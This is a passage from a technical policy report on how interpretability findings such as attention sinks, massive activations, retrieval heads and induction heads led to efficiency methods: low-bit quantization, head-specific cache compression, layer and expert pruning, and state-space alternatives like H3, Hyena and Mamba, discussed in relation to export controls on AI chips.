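Quantization makes numbers smaller by rounding them to a limited set of levels. In a common 8-bit scheme the levels run from −127 to 127, and the software chooses the step between them so that the largest value in a group just fits:

step = largest absolute value ÷ 127

Take four ordinary activations (0.40, −0.90, 1.10 and −1.27) and round them first on their own, then together with a fifth value as large as the activations in the gating experiment:

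| Largest value in the group | Step | 0.40 becomes | −0.90 becomes | 1.10 becomes | −1.27 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.27 | 0.01 | 0.40 | −0.90 | 1.10 | −1.27 |
| 94 | 0.74 | 0.74 | −0.74 | 0.74 | −1.48 |
| 1,053 | 8.29 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the group includes the value 1,053, the other four round to zero. Even a value of 94 badly distorts them. With 4 bits, there are only about 15 levels, so a much smaller outlier causes the same errors.

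This matters for export controls because rounding the activations as well as the weights changes which resource a developer saves. Rounding only the weights saves memory and bandwidth, but the chip usually converts them back to 16 bits before it multiplies. If both weights and activations have 8 bits, an H20 or H200 can do roughly twice as many operations per second. Halving the bits while doubling the rate leaves total processing performance, the measure used in the American thresholds, unchanged. Low-bit activations therefore ease the shortage of arithmetic capacity that the 2023 controls caused.

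### How sinks and massive activations are linked

Engineers found the outliers before anyone could explain them. Dettmers and colleagues described them in *LLM.int8()* (2022), which presents a method for running large models with 8-bit numbers. According to *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026), the 2022 work found that large enough models develop a few features with extreme values, and that 8-bit inference loses accuracy unless it preserves those values. The method therefore multiplies the affected columns in 16-bit precision and everything else in 8-bit.

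*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) linked these values to attention sinks. The researchers gave each head of GPT-2, a small older model, an extra learned key and value, and most of the attention moved from the real tokens to this pair. The massive activations apparently supplied a constant that the architecture lacked.

Later research fills in much of the chain:

1. A feed-forward block in an early layer produces a few huge numbers for the first token. Qiu and colleagues saw this at around the fifth layer.
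2. Later layers only add to the token's vector, so the huge numbers persist through most of the model.
3. Before each attention part, a normalization step scales the vector to a standard size. The huge numbers then dominate it, and it looks nearly the same whatever the token was.
4. The heads compute almost the same key from it every time, so their queries can reliably match it, and the first token becomes a sink.

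*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) cites recent analyses that identify the normalization step as central to the link between massive activations and attention sinks. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that reducing the massive activations generally weakened the sinks too, though not steadily.

However, attention sinks and extreme activations do not always occur together, so an engineer who removes one cannot assume the other will disappear. In Alibaba's experiments, gates on the values cut the largest activations from 1,053 to 125, but 30% of attention stayed on the first token. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) also reports a strong sink without large outliers.

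Extreme activations can come from very few weights. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Yu and colleagues removed a single weight from a feed-forward block of a model with billions of parameters, and the model could no longer produce sensible text. That weight creates a massive activation. Keeping a handful of such numbers at full precision takes almost no extra memory and makes simple rounding of the rest work much better.

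### Training models without outliers

The methods so far work around the outliers. In *Quantizable Transformers* (2023), Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort tried to keep them from forming. They traced outliers to heads that need to leave a token's vector unchanged. To do so, a head must give every token with a sizeable value a weight of exactly 0, but softmax only approaches 0 as the gaps between scores grow. With 4,095 other tokens at a score of 0, a sink needs a score of about 12.9 to take 99% of the weight and 17.5 to take 99.99%. Training keeps widening the gap, which produces extreme values elsewhere in the network. They proposed a "clipped" softmax that can reach exactly 0, and a gate much like the one Alibaba later used. Qiu and colleagues call this the work closest to theirs, and note that it tested gating on BERT and image models to make them easier to quantize.

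Developers and researchers have since aimed for the same result in large language models. Alibaba Cloud says the gate in Qwen3-Next helps eliminate attention sinks and massive activations and keeps the model numerically stable. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, lists a method called outlier-safe pre-training, which changes the training recipe so that the finished model tolerates 4-bit rounding. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* notes, however, that the extra layer a gate requires increases memory use during training.

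Work on removing outliers is unfinished. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes massive activations as a significant problem for training and serving at low precision. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* documents them even in models that replace most attention layers with ones that need less compute.

Several developers still use 4-bit numbers, but it is unclear how much work on outliers helped them do so. OpenAI stores most of gpt-oss's weights with 4.25 bits each, so the larger model fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. MIT Han Lab speculates that the learned sinks helped make this possible. There are two reasons to doubt this. OpenAI reports compressing weights, while sinks are associated with outliers in the activations. And *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* suggests that gpt-oss still relies on massive activations,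 because its learned sinks carry no value vector and so cannot supply the missing constant.

DeepSeek went further with V4.1-Flash, training the model with a 4-bit cache, and reports only a marginal loss in performance. The 4-bit cache and the sharing of cache entries between layers together reduced the main cache to 890 bytes per token, compared with 262,144 bytes for the reference model, which has a much older design.

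Another approach is to limit the effect of outliers without removing them. If each block of 32 numbers has its own scale, an outlier reduces the precision of at most 31 others. OpenAI's 4-bit format works this way, and storing the scale for each block adds the extra quarter of a bit per number. DeepSeek's 8-bit training, which does not rest on interpretability, also uses separate scales for small groups of numbers.

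There is little public evidence of how much Chinese developers would gain from outlier-free models on domestic chips. *DeepSeek-V4* reports tests on Huawei's Ascend chips, but they concern a way to overlap communication with computation, not low-bit numbers. In principle, outlier-free models should help most on chips whose only 8-bit arithmetic is integer. Floating-point formats have less need of them because they space their levels more closely near zero, which more often preserves small values alongside a large one.

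### The three tests applied

StreamingLLM easily passes the **lineage** test, since the team that explained the sinks also built the method. The credit for learned sinks is weaker than it may look. MIT Han Lab writes that OpenAI explicitly attributes its design to StreamingLLM, but in the model card OpenAI only calls the design "similar to" off-by-one attention and attention sinks. DeepSeek's acknowledgement is clearer.

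The sink finding also does well on **method**. Xiao and colleagues found by trial and error that dropping early tokens broke the model, but they then inspected attention maps, derived an explanation from softmax and checked it with the line breaks. This makes StreamingLLM an interpretability-derived gain, even though it came from an efficiency laboratory and an intern's assignment at Meta to handle long conversations. Detailed reverse-engineering of the mechanism came much later. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026), which traces the sink in that model largely to a learned bias in its queries, appeared eight months after OpenAI released gpt-oss.

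The main benefit of gated attention came from comparing architectures, not from interpretability. Qiu and colleagues noticed that many designs used gates but that no one had isolated their effect, so they trained variants and chose the one with the best results. They examined sinks and activations afterwards to explain why it worked. *Quantizable Transformers* is a better example of a gain from interpretability, because it starts with an explanation of what certain attention heads do and proposes a gate based on that explanation.

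All these cases look less important under the **counterfactual** test. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that Han and colleagues were working at the same time on a similar attention pattern, derived from a theoretical analysis of why models fail on long texts. Miller had also published his change to softmax by then. Without StreamingLLM, developers would probably have had an equivalent within months. Alibaba's comparison shows that a well-funded laboratory can find a good gate without starting from sinks. Using a separate scale for each small block of numbers limits the damage from outliers, whether or not anyone knows what causes them.

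## Redundant heads and layers

A head that puts nearly all of its attention on the first token adds almost nothing to the model's output, yet the chip still computes its scores and stores its keys and values. Since 2019 researchers have found many such parts in trained models, first heads and later whole layers. Engineers either remove these parts or keep them and give them a smaller cache.

### Heads that a model can do without

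Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, switched off attention heads in BERT and in a translation model with 16 heads per layer. In one component of the translation model, removing a single head made a statistically significant difference to the translations for only 8 of the 96 heads, and half of those removals improved them. Most layers worked about as well with one head as with all of them. The main exception was the last layer that connects the translation to the source sentence, where keeping only one head lowered the model's score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by more than 13 points from 36.

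These results do not mean that a model needs only one head per layer. Heads can stand in for one another, so each may be dispensable only while the others remain. To find out how many could go at once, Michel and colleagues ranked all heads by a sensitivity score:

head importance = average over texts of |∂loss ÷ ∂mask|

The mask is a number that multiplies each head's output, and it equals 1 in normal operation. The derivative of the loss with respect to the mask shows how much the loss would change if the head were turned down slightly. One forward and one backward pass through the model give this score for every head. The researchers removed the lowest-scoring heads first and could drop 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% in BERT before performance fell noticeably. Removing more heads made it fall sharply.

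The gain in speed was small. With half its heads removed, BERT ran up to 17.5% faster on large batches and no faster on single examples. BERT could lose only 40% of its heads without harm, so removing half also lowers accuracy.

The redundancy develops during training. In a smaller translation model, heads were about equally important in the first two passes through the data, and the unimportant ones emerged later. Fu and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. They measured each head's activity as the share of its attention that does not go to the sink, and this activity became more uneven across heads during training. They call this "head collapse" and found it in Llama, gpt-oss and Qwen3-Next. To make use of the idle heads, they added a training penalty for uneven activity, and they report consistent improvements in models of up to 2 billion parameters. If this also works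 at larger scales, developers would get a better model from the same training run and have fewer heads to prune.

### Retrieval heads

The translation model depended most on heads that fetch information from the source text. Language models have a comparable group. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asked a question that only the needle answers. For each token of the answer, they checked where every head was attending. If the token with the head's highest weight lay in the needle and matched the token that the model was writing, they counted it as copied by that head:

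retrieval score = needle tokens the head copied ÷ all tokens in the needle

A head that copies 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.9. The researchers averaged each head's scores over about 600 tests per model, using texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and called it a retrieval head if its average exceeded 0.1. Only about 3% to 6% of heads met this threshold, and between 45% and 73% scored zero. The proportions were similar in four model families and in a mixture-of-experts model. Fine-tuned versions of a model mostly used the same retrieval heads as the original, so an operator can probably identify these heads once and reuse the list for the fine-tuned versions.

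Disabling these heads showed that the models depend on them. With the top 50 disabled, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 on the needle test. The models still wrote fluent sentences, but they made up the answer. Disabling random heads did much less damage.

Wu and colleagues also tested mathematics and general knowledge. Removing retrieval heads had little effect when a model answered directly, but it did much worse when it first wrote out its reasoning, because it could no longer reliably look back at the question and its own earlier steps. Compression that harms retrieval heads should therefore hurt reasoning models in particular. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) uses the same retrieval score to try to improve models' performance on long texts rather than their efficiency.

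### Full caches for some heads only

If only a few heads look far back, the others hardly need old keys and values. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *RazorAttention*, turned this into a compression method at Huawei, whose AI chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. For models with the now-common rotary position encoding, it works as follows:

1. The software feeds the model a few thousand random tokens, repeated four times. Because the text is meaningless, a head can only help by finding earlier copies.
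2. It measures how much each head attends to the earlier copy of the current token (an "echo" head) or to the token that came after that copy (an induction head).
3. The 14% of heads with the highest induction scores and the 1% with the highest echo scores keep a full cache.
4. The other heads keep the first 4 tokens and the most recent fifth of the text, or the latest 4,000 tokens if that is more.
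5. The software averages the keys and values it drops into one "compensation token", which softmax counts as many times as there were dropped tokens.

On long texts the cache shrinks to about a third of its full size (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.32). On LongBench, a collection of long-text tests, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 45.97 with the smaller cache and 46.15 with the full one. StreamingLLM, which treats all heads alike, scored 22.29.

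A control experiment checked whether the choice of heads mattered. On questions about long documents, Tang and colleagues kept only the latest 4,000 tokens in most heads and varied which ones they protected:

| Heads with a full cache | Score |
|---|---|
| All | 46.9% |
| Retrieval heads | 45.5% |
| Random heads | 40.7% |
| None | 40.8% |

Protecting random heads was no better than protecting none. But protecting only the small group that Wu and colleagues identified might not be enough. On a needle test, protecting 6% of the heads gave a score of 69.5%, and protecting 15% gave 86.6%, close to the 87.1% scored with the full cache. The two teams selected heads differently, so their groups may not contain the same heads.

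Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, measured each head's importance by its effect on the output. The first author had also worked on StreamingLLM and on the retrieval-head study. The method gives each key-value head a gate α between 0 and 1:

head output = α × (output with the full cache) + (1 − α) × (output with sinks and recent tokens only)

All gates start at 1. The model then has to recall ten random passkeys hidden in a long text, while training adjusts the gates and its weights stay fixed. One term of the loss penalizes any change in the model's final vectors and another penalizes high gates, so a gate stays high only if its head needs the full text. Training takes a few hours on eight A100s, an older Nvidia chip. Afterwards, heads with gates above a cut-off keep the full cache, and the rest keep only sinks and at most a few hundred recent tokens. In a direct comparison,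 the gates identified the important heads better than attention patterns did.

In Llama-2-7B, where every attention head has its own keys and values, a quarter of the heads needed the full cache. In Llama-3-8B, where four attention heads share one set, half did. If 15% of attention heads retrieve and are scattered at random, the probability that a group of four contains at least one is 1 − 0.85⁴, or 48%, so chance alone would produce roughly the same share. RazorAttention also keeps the full cache for a whole group if any head in it qualifies, so it probably saves less than two thirds of the cache on models with shared keys and values.

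Xiao and colleagues report that total memory use fell by a factor of up to 2.55 in the older model and 1.67 in the newer one. Generation became up to 2.18 and 1.50 times faster, and prompt processing up to 1.73 and 1.63 times faster. Prompt processing sped up because most heads no longer compare every token with all earlier ones, so the method helps with a shortage of computing power as well as memory. With 8-bit weights and a 4-bit cache, a single A100 could hold a context of 3.3 million tokens, 6.4 times as many as without either technique. Most of this gain comes from quantization, which alone makes the cache four times smaller by going from 16 bits to 4.

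The reference model has 64 × 8 = 512 key-value heads, and at full length each one's cache takes up 64 MiB. A head that keeps only 1,024 tokens needs 0.5 MiB:

| Heads with a full cache | Cache at full length | Conversations per H200 | Conversations per H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 32 GiB | 2 | 0 |
| 256 (half) | 16.1 GiB | 4 | 1 |
| 128 (a quarter) | 8.2 GiB | 8 | 3 |

The middle row is more realistic, because the reference model shares key-value heads. Even so, an H20 can now hold one full-length conversation, which it could not do before, and it generates each token in roughly 20 milliseconds, about as fast as an H200 with the full cache.

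Many newer models leave less room for this saving. In gpt-oss, half the layers already attend only to the latest 128 tokens. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention stores one compressed entry per token, shared by all heads, so idle heads have no separate cache for an operator to shrink.

### Layers that change little

Removing a layer saves more kinds of resources than shrinking a head's cache, because it eliminates the layer's weights and its computation for every token as well as its share of the cache. If the reference model lost 16 of its 64 layers, its full-length cache would fall from 32 to 24 GiB.

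ShortGPT removes the layers with the lowest block influence, which are those that change the direction of the vectors least. *FoldGPT* (2024) reports a cosine similarity above 0.9 between the input and output of most middle layers in the models it examined, which corresponds to a block influence below 0.1. Men and colleagues used ShortGPT to remove about a quarter of the parameters from four models without retraining them. The models kept between 85% and 92% of their average score on 13 tests. Three competing methods kept between 69% and 80% on Llama-2-7B.

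Removing 9 of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers would make it run 1.39 times as fast if every layer took the same time and nothing else took any time. In a test with a quantized version, the model ran only 1.19 times as fast.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, cut out blocks of consecutive layers. Since each layer only adds to the running vector, leaving out a few small additions should change little, provided that the layers after the gap receive nearly the same input as before. For every possible block, the researchers measured the angle between the vector that enters it and the vector that leaves it:

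angular distance = arccos(cosine similarity) ÷ π

They removed the block with the smallest distance, then repaired the join with extra training, which they call "healing". Healing used at most 328 million tokens, while Meta trained Llama 2 on more than 2 trillion. Llama-2 models lost 45% to 55% of their layers before their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell abruptly to the level of guessing. The same drop came at about 35% for Mistral-7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for Qwen models.

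Most models apply a normalization step before each layer, which has the side effect of making the running vector grow. Men and colleagues attribute the low scores of late layers to this growth. According to *Void in Language Models* (2025), the normalization step helps stabilize training but may also leave deep layers contributing little to it.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) tested whether deeper models perform longer chains of computation. Skipping a layer in the second half of a model hardly changed the later layers' computations, so these layers do not build much on one another. The layers of a shallow model also lined up in order with those of a deeper one trained separately, which suggests that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more steps. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that models also under-use their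 depth across different sizes, training strategies and task demands. It tested Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including the base models from which DeepSeek made its small reasoning models. The paper offers no remedy and describes some of its measures as unstable.

Pruning only reduces the hardware needed to run a finished model. Making every layer useful would be worth more, because a developer could get a better model for the same training compute or train a shallower one from the start.

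### Where pruning breaks

The favourable results come largely from multiple-choice tests, where the model only has to rank a few given answers. Tasks that require it to write give a different picture:

| Method and model | MMLU, before and after | Writing task, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ShortGPT, Llama-2-7B | 45.4 → 44.0 | Summaries: 19.4 → 0.7 |
| ShortGPT, Baichuan2-7B | 53.9 → 45.8 | Summaries: 20.8 → 0.04 |
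| ShortGPT, Llama-2-13B | 55.0 → 54.7 | Summaries: 23.5 → 17.6 |
| StreamingLLM with half the cache, Llama-3-70B | 79.4 → 77.5 | Programming: 47.9 → 5.6 |
| DuoAttention with half the cache, Llama-3-70B | 79.4 → 79.4 | Programming: 47.9 → 47.1 |

After losing 9 layers, Llama-2-7B could still answer multiple-choice questions but could no longer summarize a text. In the quantized version, perplexity rose from 8.0 to 40.8 while the MMLU score stayed at 43, so a developer who looked only at MMLU would conclude that the missing layers had done nothing.

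Men and colleagues suspect that errors accumulate when a model generates text, because each token depends on the ones before it. Suppose pruning adds a 0.1% chance at each token of an error that irreparably derails the text. A one-letter answer would be almost unaffected, but a 1,000-token text would have only a 37% chance of avoiding such an error, and a 10,000-token text would have almost no chance. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer.

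Gromov and colleagues tested a rival explanation, that deep layers store little knowledge but matter for harder computations. They had a pruned Llama-2-70B write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions. Its score held up about as well as with direct answers, whereas it should have dropped early if the length of the output were the problem. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, performance declined as soon as they removed any layers. The same happened on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, so test format does not fully explain the difference.

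This evidence only weakly favours the second explanation. Even before pruning, the model scored about 43% on MMLU when it wrote out its reasoning and 69% when it answered directly, so the written steps were not helping it. Both explanations could also be true, with accumulated errors mattering most in small models. Either way, removing layers without substantial retraining is poorly suited to the mathematical and programming work of current reasoning models.

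Head-specific caches avoid most of this damage because they remove nothing that the remaining heads need. But RazorAttention and DuoAttention use artificial copying tasks to choose heads, so they might miss a head that combines scattered pieces of information without copying any of them. LongBench covers some such cases, but most of its tests call for short outputs.

### Pruning experts

Developers can also remove some of the experts, or parallel sub-networks, from a mixture-of-experts model. Each token still uses the same number of experts, so the arithmetic per token stays the same, but the model needs less memory. Memory is the bigger obstacle with these models because all experts must be loaded even though each token uses only a few.

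In 2025 researchers at the American chip company Cerebras published REAP, a method that ranks experts by how heavily the model weights them and how large their outputs are. They reported that two Chinese models, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi K2, performed almost as well on programming tasks with half their experts removed. At 8 bits per weight, this cuts the Qwen model from 480 gigabytes to about 250. An operator would need three H20s instead of six to hold it with some room for caches.

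REAP ranks experts using internal measurements, without an explanation of what each expert does, so the saving does not come from interpretability as defined here. The ranking also depends on the sample texts used to produce it. An expert that contributes little to program code may be essential for a language or subject missing from the sample.

### Pruning followed by retraining

Pruning can also save compute during training, not just afterward. Developers often want a family of models in several sizes, and normally train each from scratch. In its Minitron project (2024), NVIDIA instead trained one model with 15 billion parameters and pruned it to 8 billion and 4 billion. NVIDIA chose what to remove by ranking heads, neurons and other parts by the size of their activations on a small sample of text. It then retrained the smaller models by distillation, in which the small model learns to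 reproduce the large model's probabilities for every next token.

Each smaller model needed up to 40 times fewer training tokens than one trained from scratch, but NVIDIA still had to train the largest model in full. If all three sizes were trained from scratch on the same number of tokens, the total compute would be proportional to 15 + 8 + 4 = 27. With pruning it is a little over 15, so the whole family takes about 1.8 times less compute, though a developer who wants only the largest model saves none.

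NVIDIA's comparison of ways to make the 4-billion-parameter model helps separate pruning from distillation. Each version trained on 100 to 150 billion tokens:

| Starting point and training | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, ordinary training | about 46 | about 24 |
| Pruned weights, ordinary training | about 51 | about 25 |
| Pruned weights, distillation | about 51 | about 38 |

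Pruning accounts for nearly all of the improvement on HellaSwag, and distillation accounts for nearly all of it on MMLU, where the first two versions scored no better than guessing. The comparison doesn't include a model with random weights trained by distillation, so it can't show how much distillation would achieve alone. But at least about half of the total gain seems to depend on the teacher. Distillation requires only the teacher's output probabilities, not knowledge of its internals.

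The saving is still useful to a country short of compute. Chinese companies release many open models in several sizes, and they could apply the method to any large model whose weights they have. The method doesn't bring them closer to the frontier, because the largest model takes as much compute as before.

### Informed choices and crude rules

Knowing a model's internals is most useful where a simple rule would choose the wrong parts to remove. For layers, a simple rule works well if the model gets a small amount of fine-tuning afterwards, known as healing. Gromov and colleagues compared their angle measurements with a rule that removes the deepest layers except the last. The rule performed badly without healing, but after healing the two methods were nearly equal on question answering and on the loss.

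The rule relied partly on knowledge of the model, since the researchers derived it, including the exception for the last layer, from their measurements. Men and colleagues also found that this layer matters, and traced its importance to the feed-forward block. Removing that block raised the perplexity of Llama-2-7B from 7.6 to 12.4, while removing the layer's attention part made almost no difference. But deleting layers one at a time would also have shown that the last layer matters.

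Informed choices have a clearer advantage with heads. Protecting random heads had no benefit in Huawei's control experiment, and there are too many combinations of heads to try them all. Michel and colleagues also tried removing each head separately and measuring the damage, but their sensitivity score was faster to compute and led to better pruning. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) uses attention sinks to decide which heads to remove. Removing heads that attend strongly to the first token left performance close to the baseline, while removing the others sometimes reduced accuracy. The signal was reliable in deeper layers but varied between models in the early ones.

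RazorAttention is also the best-documented case of a Chinese company building on an American interpretability finding. Tang and colleagues say the best-known study of induction heads, by researchers at Anthropic, motivated their algorithm. They describe RazorAttention as the first method to use interpretability to choose heads for cache compression. An international team led by a researcher at Peking University carried out the later retrieval-head study and named cache compression as a possible use.

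Without the Anthropic study, Huawei would probably have found another way before long. An earlier method called FastGen already examined attention patterns and dropped different tokens in different heads. DuoAttention shows that a team can find the important heads by optimization, using a technique adapted from pruning image networks, without needing to know what the heads do. Its designers already knew about retrieval heads, but the training procedure would have worked just as well if nobody had described those heads.

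## Induction heads and cheaper replacements for attention

Before Huawei used induction heads to choose which parts of a trained model's cache to keep, American researchers had used them to design layers that could replace attention altogether. The researchers already knew that attention takes a lot of computation on long texts. Studying induction heads gave them an idea of what a more efficient layer would have to do, and a quick way to test whether it could.

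### The two-step circuit

Researchers at Anthropic discovered induction heads while taking apart very small transformers that had two attention layers and no feed-forward blocks. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a pair of heads in different layers that work together:

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about the previous token into each token's vector.
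2. The induction head, in a later layer, looks for a token whose predecessor was the same as the current token. It attends to that token and makes the model more likely to write it next.

One example is the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, where the model splits "Dursleys" into "D", "urs" and "leys". After the first step, the vector of "leys" also contains the information that "urs" came before it. When "urs" appears again, the induction head uses this information to attend to "leys" and predict it. The same rule can also produce wrong predictions. When "Mrs Potter" first appears, the model predicts "Dursley" after "Mrs" because "Dursley" followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

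The rule works for any tokens, so Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by showing the model random tokens and then repeating them. They also tested why the circuit needs two layers. Their explanation was that the key of a token has to contain information about the token before it, which a single ordinary layer cannot supply. They therefore built this information into the keys:

new key of token j = s × (key of token j) + (1 − s) × (key of token j − 1)

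Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. With this change, even one-layer models learned to use earlier text well, and deeper models learned to do so sooner. The short convolution in *Primer* has a similar effect.

Olsson and colleagues suspect that induction heads do much more than repeat phrases. They measured in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text, by comparing the model's loss at the 50th and 500th tokens. Early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and induction heads formed during the same period. A difference of 0.4 means perplexity is about a third lower at the 500th token than at the 50th.

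In small models without feed-forward blocks, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. For large models, the 2022 evidence is only a correlation, and some more general ability, such as combining the work of several layers, could explain both changes. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports removing induction heads from somewhat larger models. Models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters could then only guess at made-up token sequences, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. Because the sequences were artificial, this does not show how much ordinary text depends on induction heads. But to use the finding in a design, an engineer only needs to believe that a language model must be able to look up information in the text it has read.

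### What state-space models lacked

Each token in an attention layer compares itself with every earlier one, so a text of twice the length needs about four times as many comparisons. A state-space model avoids this by reading the text one token at a time and keeping a summary of fixed size, called the state. In outline:

new state = A × old state + B × current token

output = C × new state

A, B and C are matrices that the model learns. If they stay the same throughout the text, the software can also process all the tokens at once during training, using a fast method from signal processing called the Fourier transform. The costs grow with the number of tokens n as follows:

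| Type of layer | Computation for a text of n tokens | Memory needed during generation |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | n² | grows with n |
| H3 | n log n | fixed |
| Mamba | n | fixed |

At 131,072 tokens, n² is about 7,700 times n log₂ n. The real saving is far smaller, because both kinds of model also multiply every token by their weights, and the Fourier transform uses AI chips less efficiently than attention does.

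State-space models were good at audio but predicted text worse than transformers. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, looked for the reason with two toy tasks inspired by the induction-head study. In the "induction head" task, the model reads random letters with a special marker among them. When the marker returns at the end, the model has to give the letter that followed it the first time. In "associative recall" it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then one of the letters. If the letter is "a", the right answer is 2. The researchers trained two-layer models on each task, with these results:

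| Layer | Induction head task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| S4D (an older state-space layer) | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated State Spaces (another older one) | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100% | 100% |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older layers could not reliably note what came after a particular token, or compare tokens that were far apart. They designed H3 to do both. It computes queries, keys and values (Q, K and V) as attention does, but combines them with two state-space models and two multiplications:

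output = Q × memory(delay(K) × V)

With the pairs above, it can work like this:

1. The delay moves every key one place later, so the signal for "a" arrives when the current token is "2". In a transformer, the head that copies the previous token does this job.
2. Multiplying by V lets the "2" through because "a" came before it, and blocks the other numbers.
3. The memory keeps the "2" for the rest of the text.
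4. When "a" returns, multiplying by Q releases the "2".

The proof that H3 can solve the task gives each letter its own head, which is easy with four letters but not with the tens of thousands of tokens in a real vocabulary.

The researchers then trained models with 125 million parameters on 50 billion tokens of ordinary web text. They also tried versions with attention in two of the 12 layers. A transformer had a perplexity of 20.6, and the state-space models compared with it as follows:

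| Main layer | Perplexity without attention | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

H3 beat the older layer by 3.0 points when neither was combined with attention, but by only 0.2 once the models had two attention layers. Although the older layer had failed the recall tests, adding two attention layers put it ahead of the transformer. This suggests that H3's special design offered little to developers who were willing to keep some attention.

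The largest hybrid, with 2.7 billion parameters, reached a perplexity of 5.4, compared with 5.7 for an existing open transformer of the same size. A hybrid half that size generated 1,240 tokens per second after prompts of 1,536 tokens, while a transformer generated 520. After prompts of 512 tokens, the figures were 1,980 and 1,340. Fu and colleagues had to develop a faster way to compute the Fourier transforms on Nvidia chips before they could train models this large. This method draws on classical numerical techniques, not on interpretability.

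For developers with few chips, the toy tasks may be more useful than H3 itself. The models in these tests had roughly 25,000 parameters and trained on at most 30 million tokens, counting repeats. By the usual formula, a run takes about 6 × 25,000 × 30 million = 4.5 × 10¹² operations. Training one of the 125-million-parameter models took about 3.75 × 10¹⁹, or 8 million times as many. An H20 running at 40% of its top speed would need about a week to do that. A developer could try hundreds of designs on the toy tasks and train only the best at larger scale. This works only if success on the toy tasks predicts success on real text.

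### Hyena and the limits of the tests

Two months after H3, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) tried to do without attention entirely in *Hyena Hierarchy*. They say their design tasks were "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability" and cite the induction-head study. They made the recall tasks harder, with larger vocabularies and sequences of up to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and used them to choose between designs. Hyena replaces H3's state-space models with filters that are as long as the text and are generated by a small network. Its compute also grows as n log n.

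At 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity with 20% less training compute, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.25. Most of its advantage came with long texts. The Hyena layer was twice as fast as a well-optimized attention layer at 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast at 64,000.

Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, several of whom had worked on H3 or Hyena, tested these claims more strictly in *Zoology* (2023). They trained 17 models on the same data, including a transformer with recent improvements such as rotary position encodings and SwiGLU. At about 360 million parameters, the transformer had a perplexity of 9.44, Hyena 10.07 and H3 10.38. Hyena still used about 19% less compute, but it no longer matched the transformer's quality.

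The researchers then looked at which tokens caused the difference. They singled out tokens that completed a pair already seen in the same text but uncommon in the training data. If an article has mentioned "Tim Rice", for example, the next "Rice" after "Tim" belongs to this group. These tokens made up only 6.4% of the total but on average accounted for 82% of the gap between the transformer and the models that replaced attention. On these tokens, a transformer with 70 million parameters did better than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

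H3 and Hyena had passed recall tests, so the tests must have been too easy. Each test text had one query, always in the same place, and the vocabularies were small. Real text requires many lookups at varying distances. Arora and colleagues therefore proposed "multi-query associative recall", in which the model reads, for example, "A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2" and then has to give the right number for A, C, F, E and B in turn.

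Two-layer transformers solved this task at every length tested, up to 512 tokens, with vectors of just 64 numbers. H3, Hyena and a similar model called RWKV needed vectors with about as many numbers as the text had tokens. Their filters use the same distances between tokens whatever the text contains, while attention selects earlier tokens based on their content.

To check this explanation, the team took a simple convolution model and added attention to three of its layers. They varied which tokens could use it:

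| Model, about 360 million parameters | Perplexity, all tokens | Perplexity, repeated pairs | Compute (trillion operations per input) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9.44 | 1.98 | 6.23 |
| Convolution model | 11.01 | 5.98 | 4.81 |
| With attention for random tokens | 12.94 | 6.17 | 5.06 |
| With attention for tokens seen before | 9.54 | 2.35 | 5.06 |
| With attention for all tokens | 8.59 | 1.95 | 5.10 |

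Attention for previously seen tokens nearly closed the gap, and attention for random tokens did not help, which is good evidence that the convolution model's problem was recall. The hybrid in the last row beat the transformer with 18% less compute, but the two were almost equal on repeated pairs, so recall does not explain why mixing convolution with attention worked better than attention alone. The models were also small and trained on just 10 billion tokens, so the size of the lead may not carry over to large models.

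### Mamba

In the same month, Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, proposed another remedy. Dao had also worked on H3. They treat the problem as one of compression: attention keeps the whole text, while a state-space model has to decide what to put in a small state. Older models updated the state in the same way for every token, so they could not choose. Mamba computes several of the update's parameters from the current token. In the simplest case:

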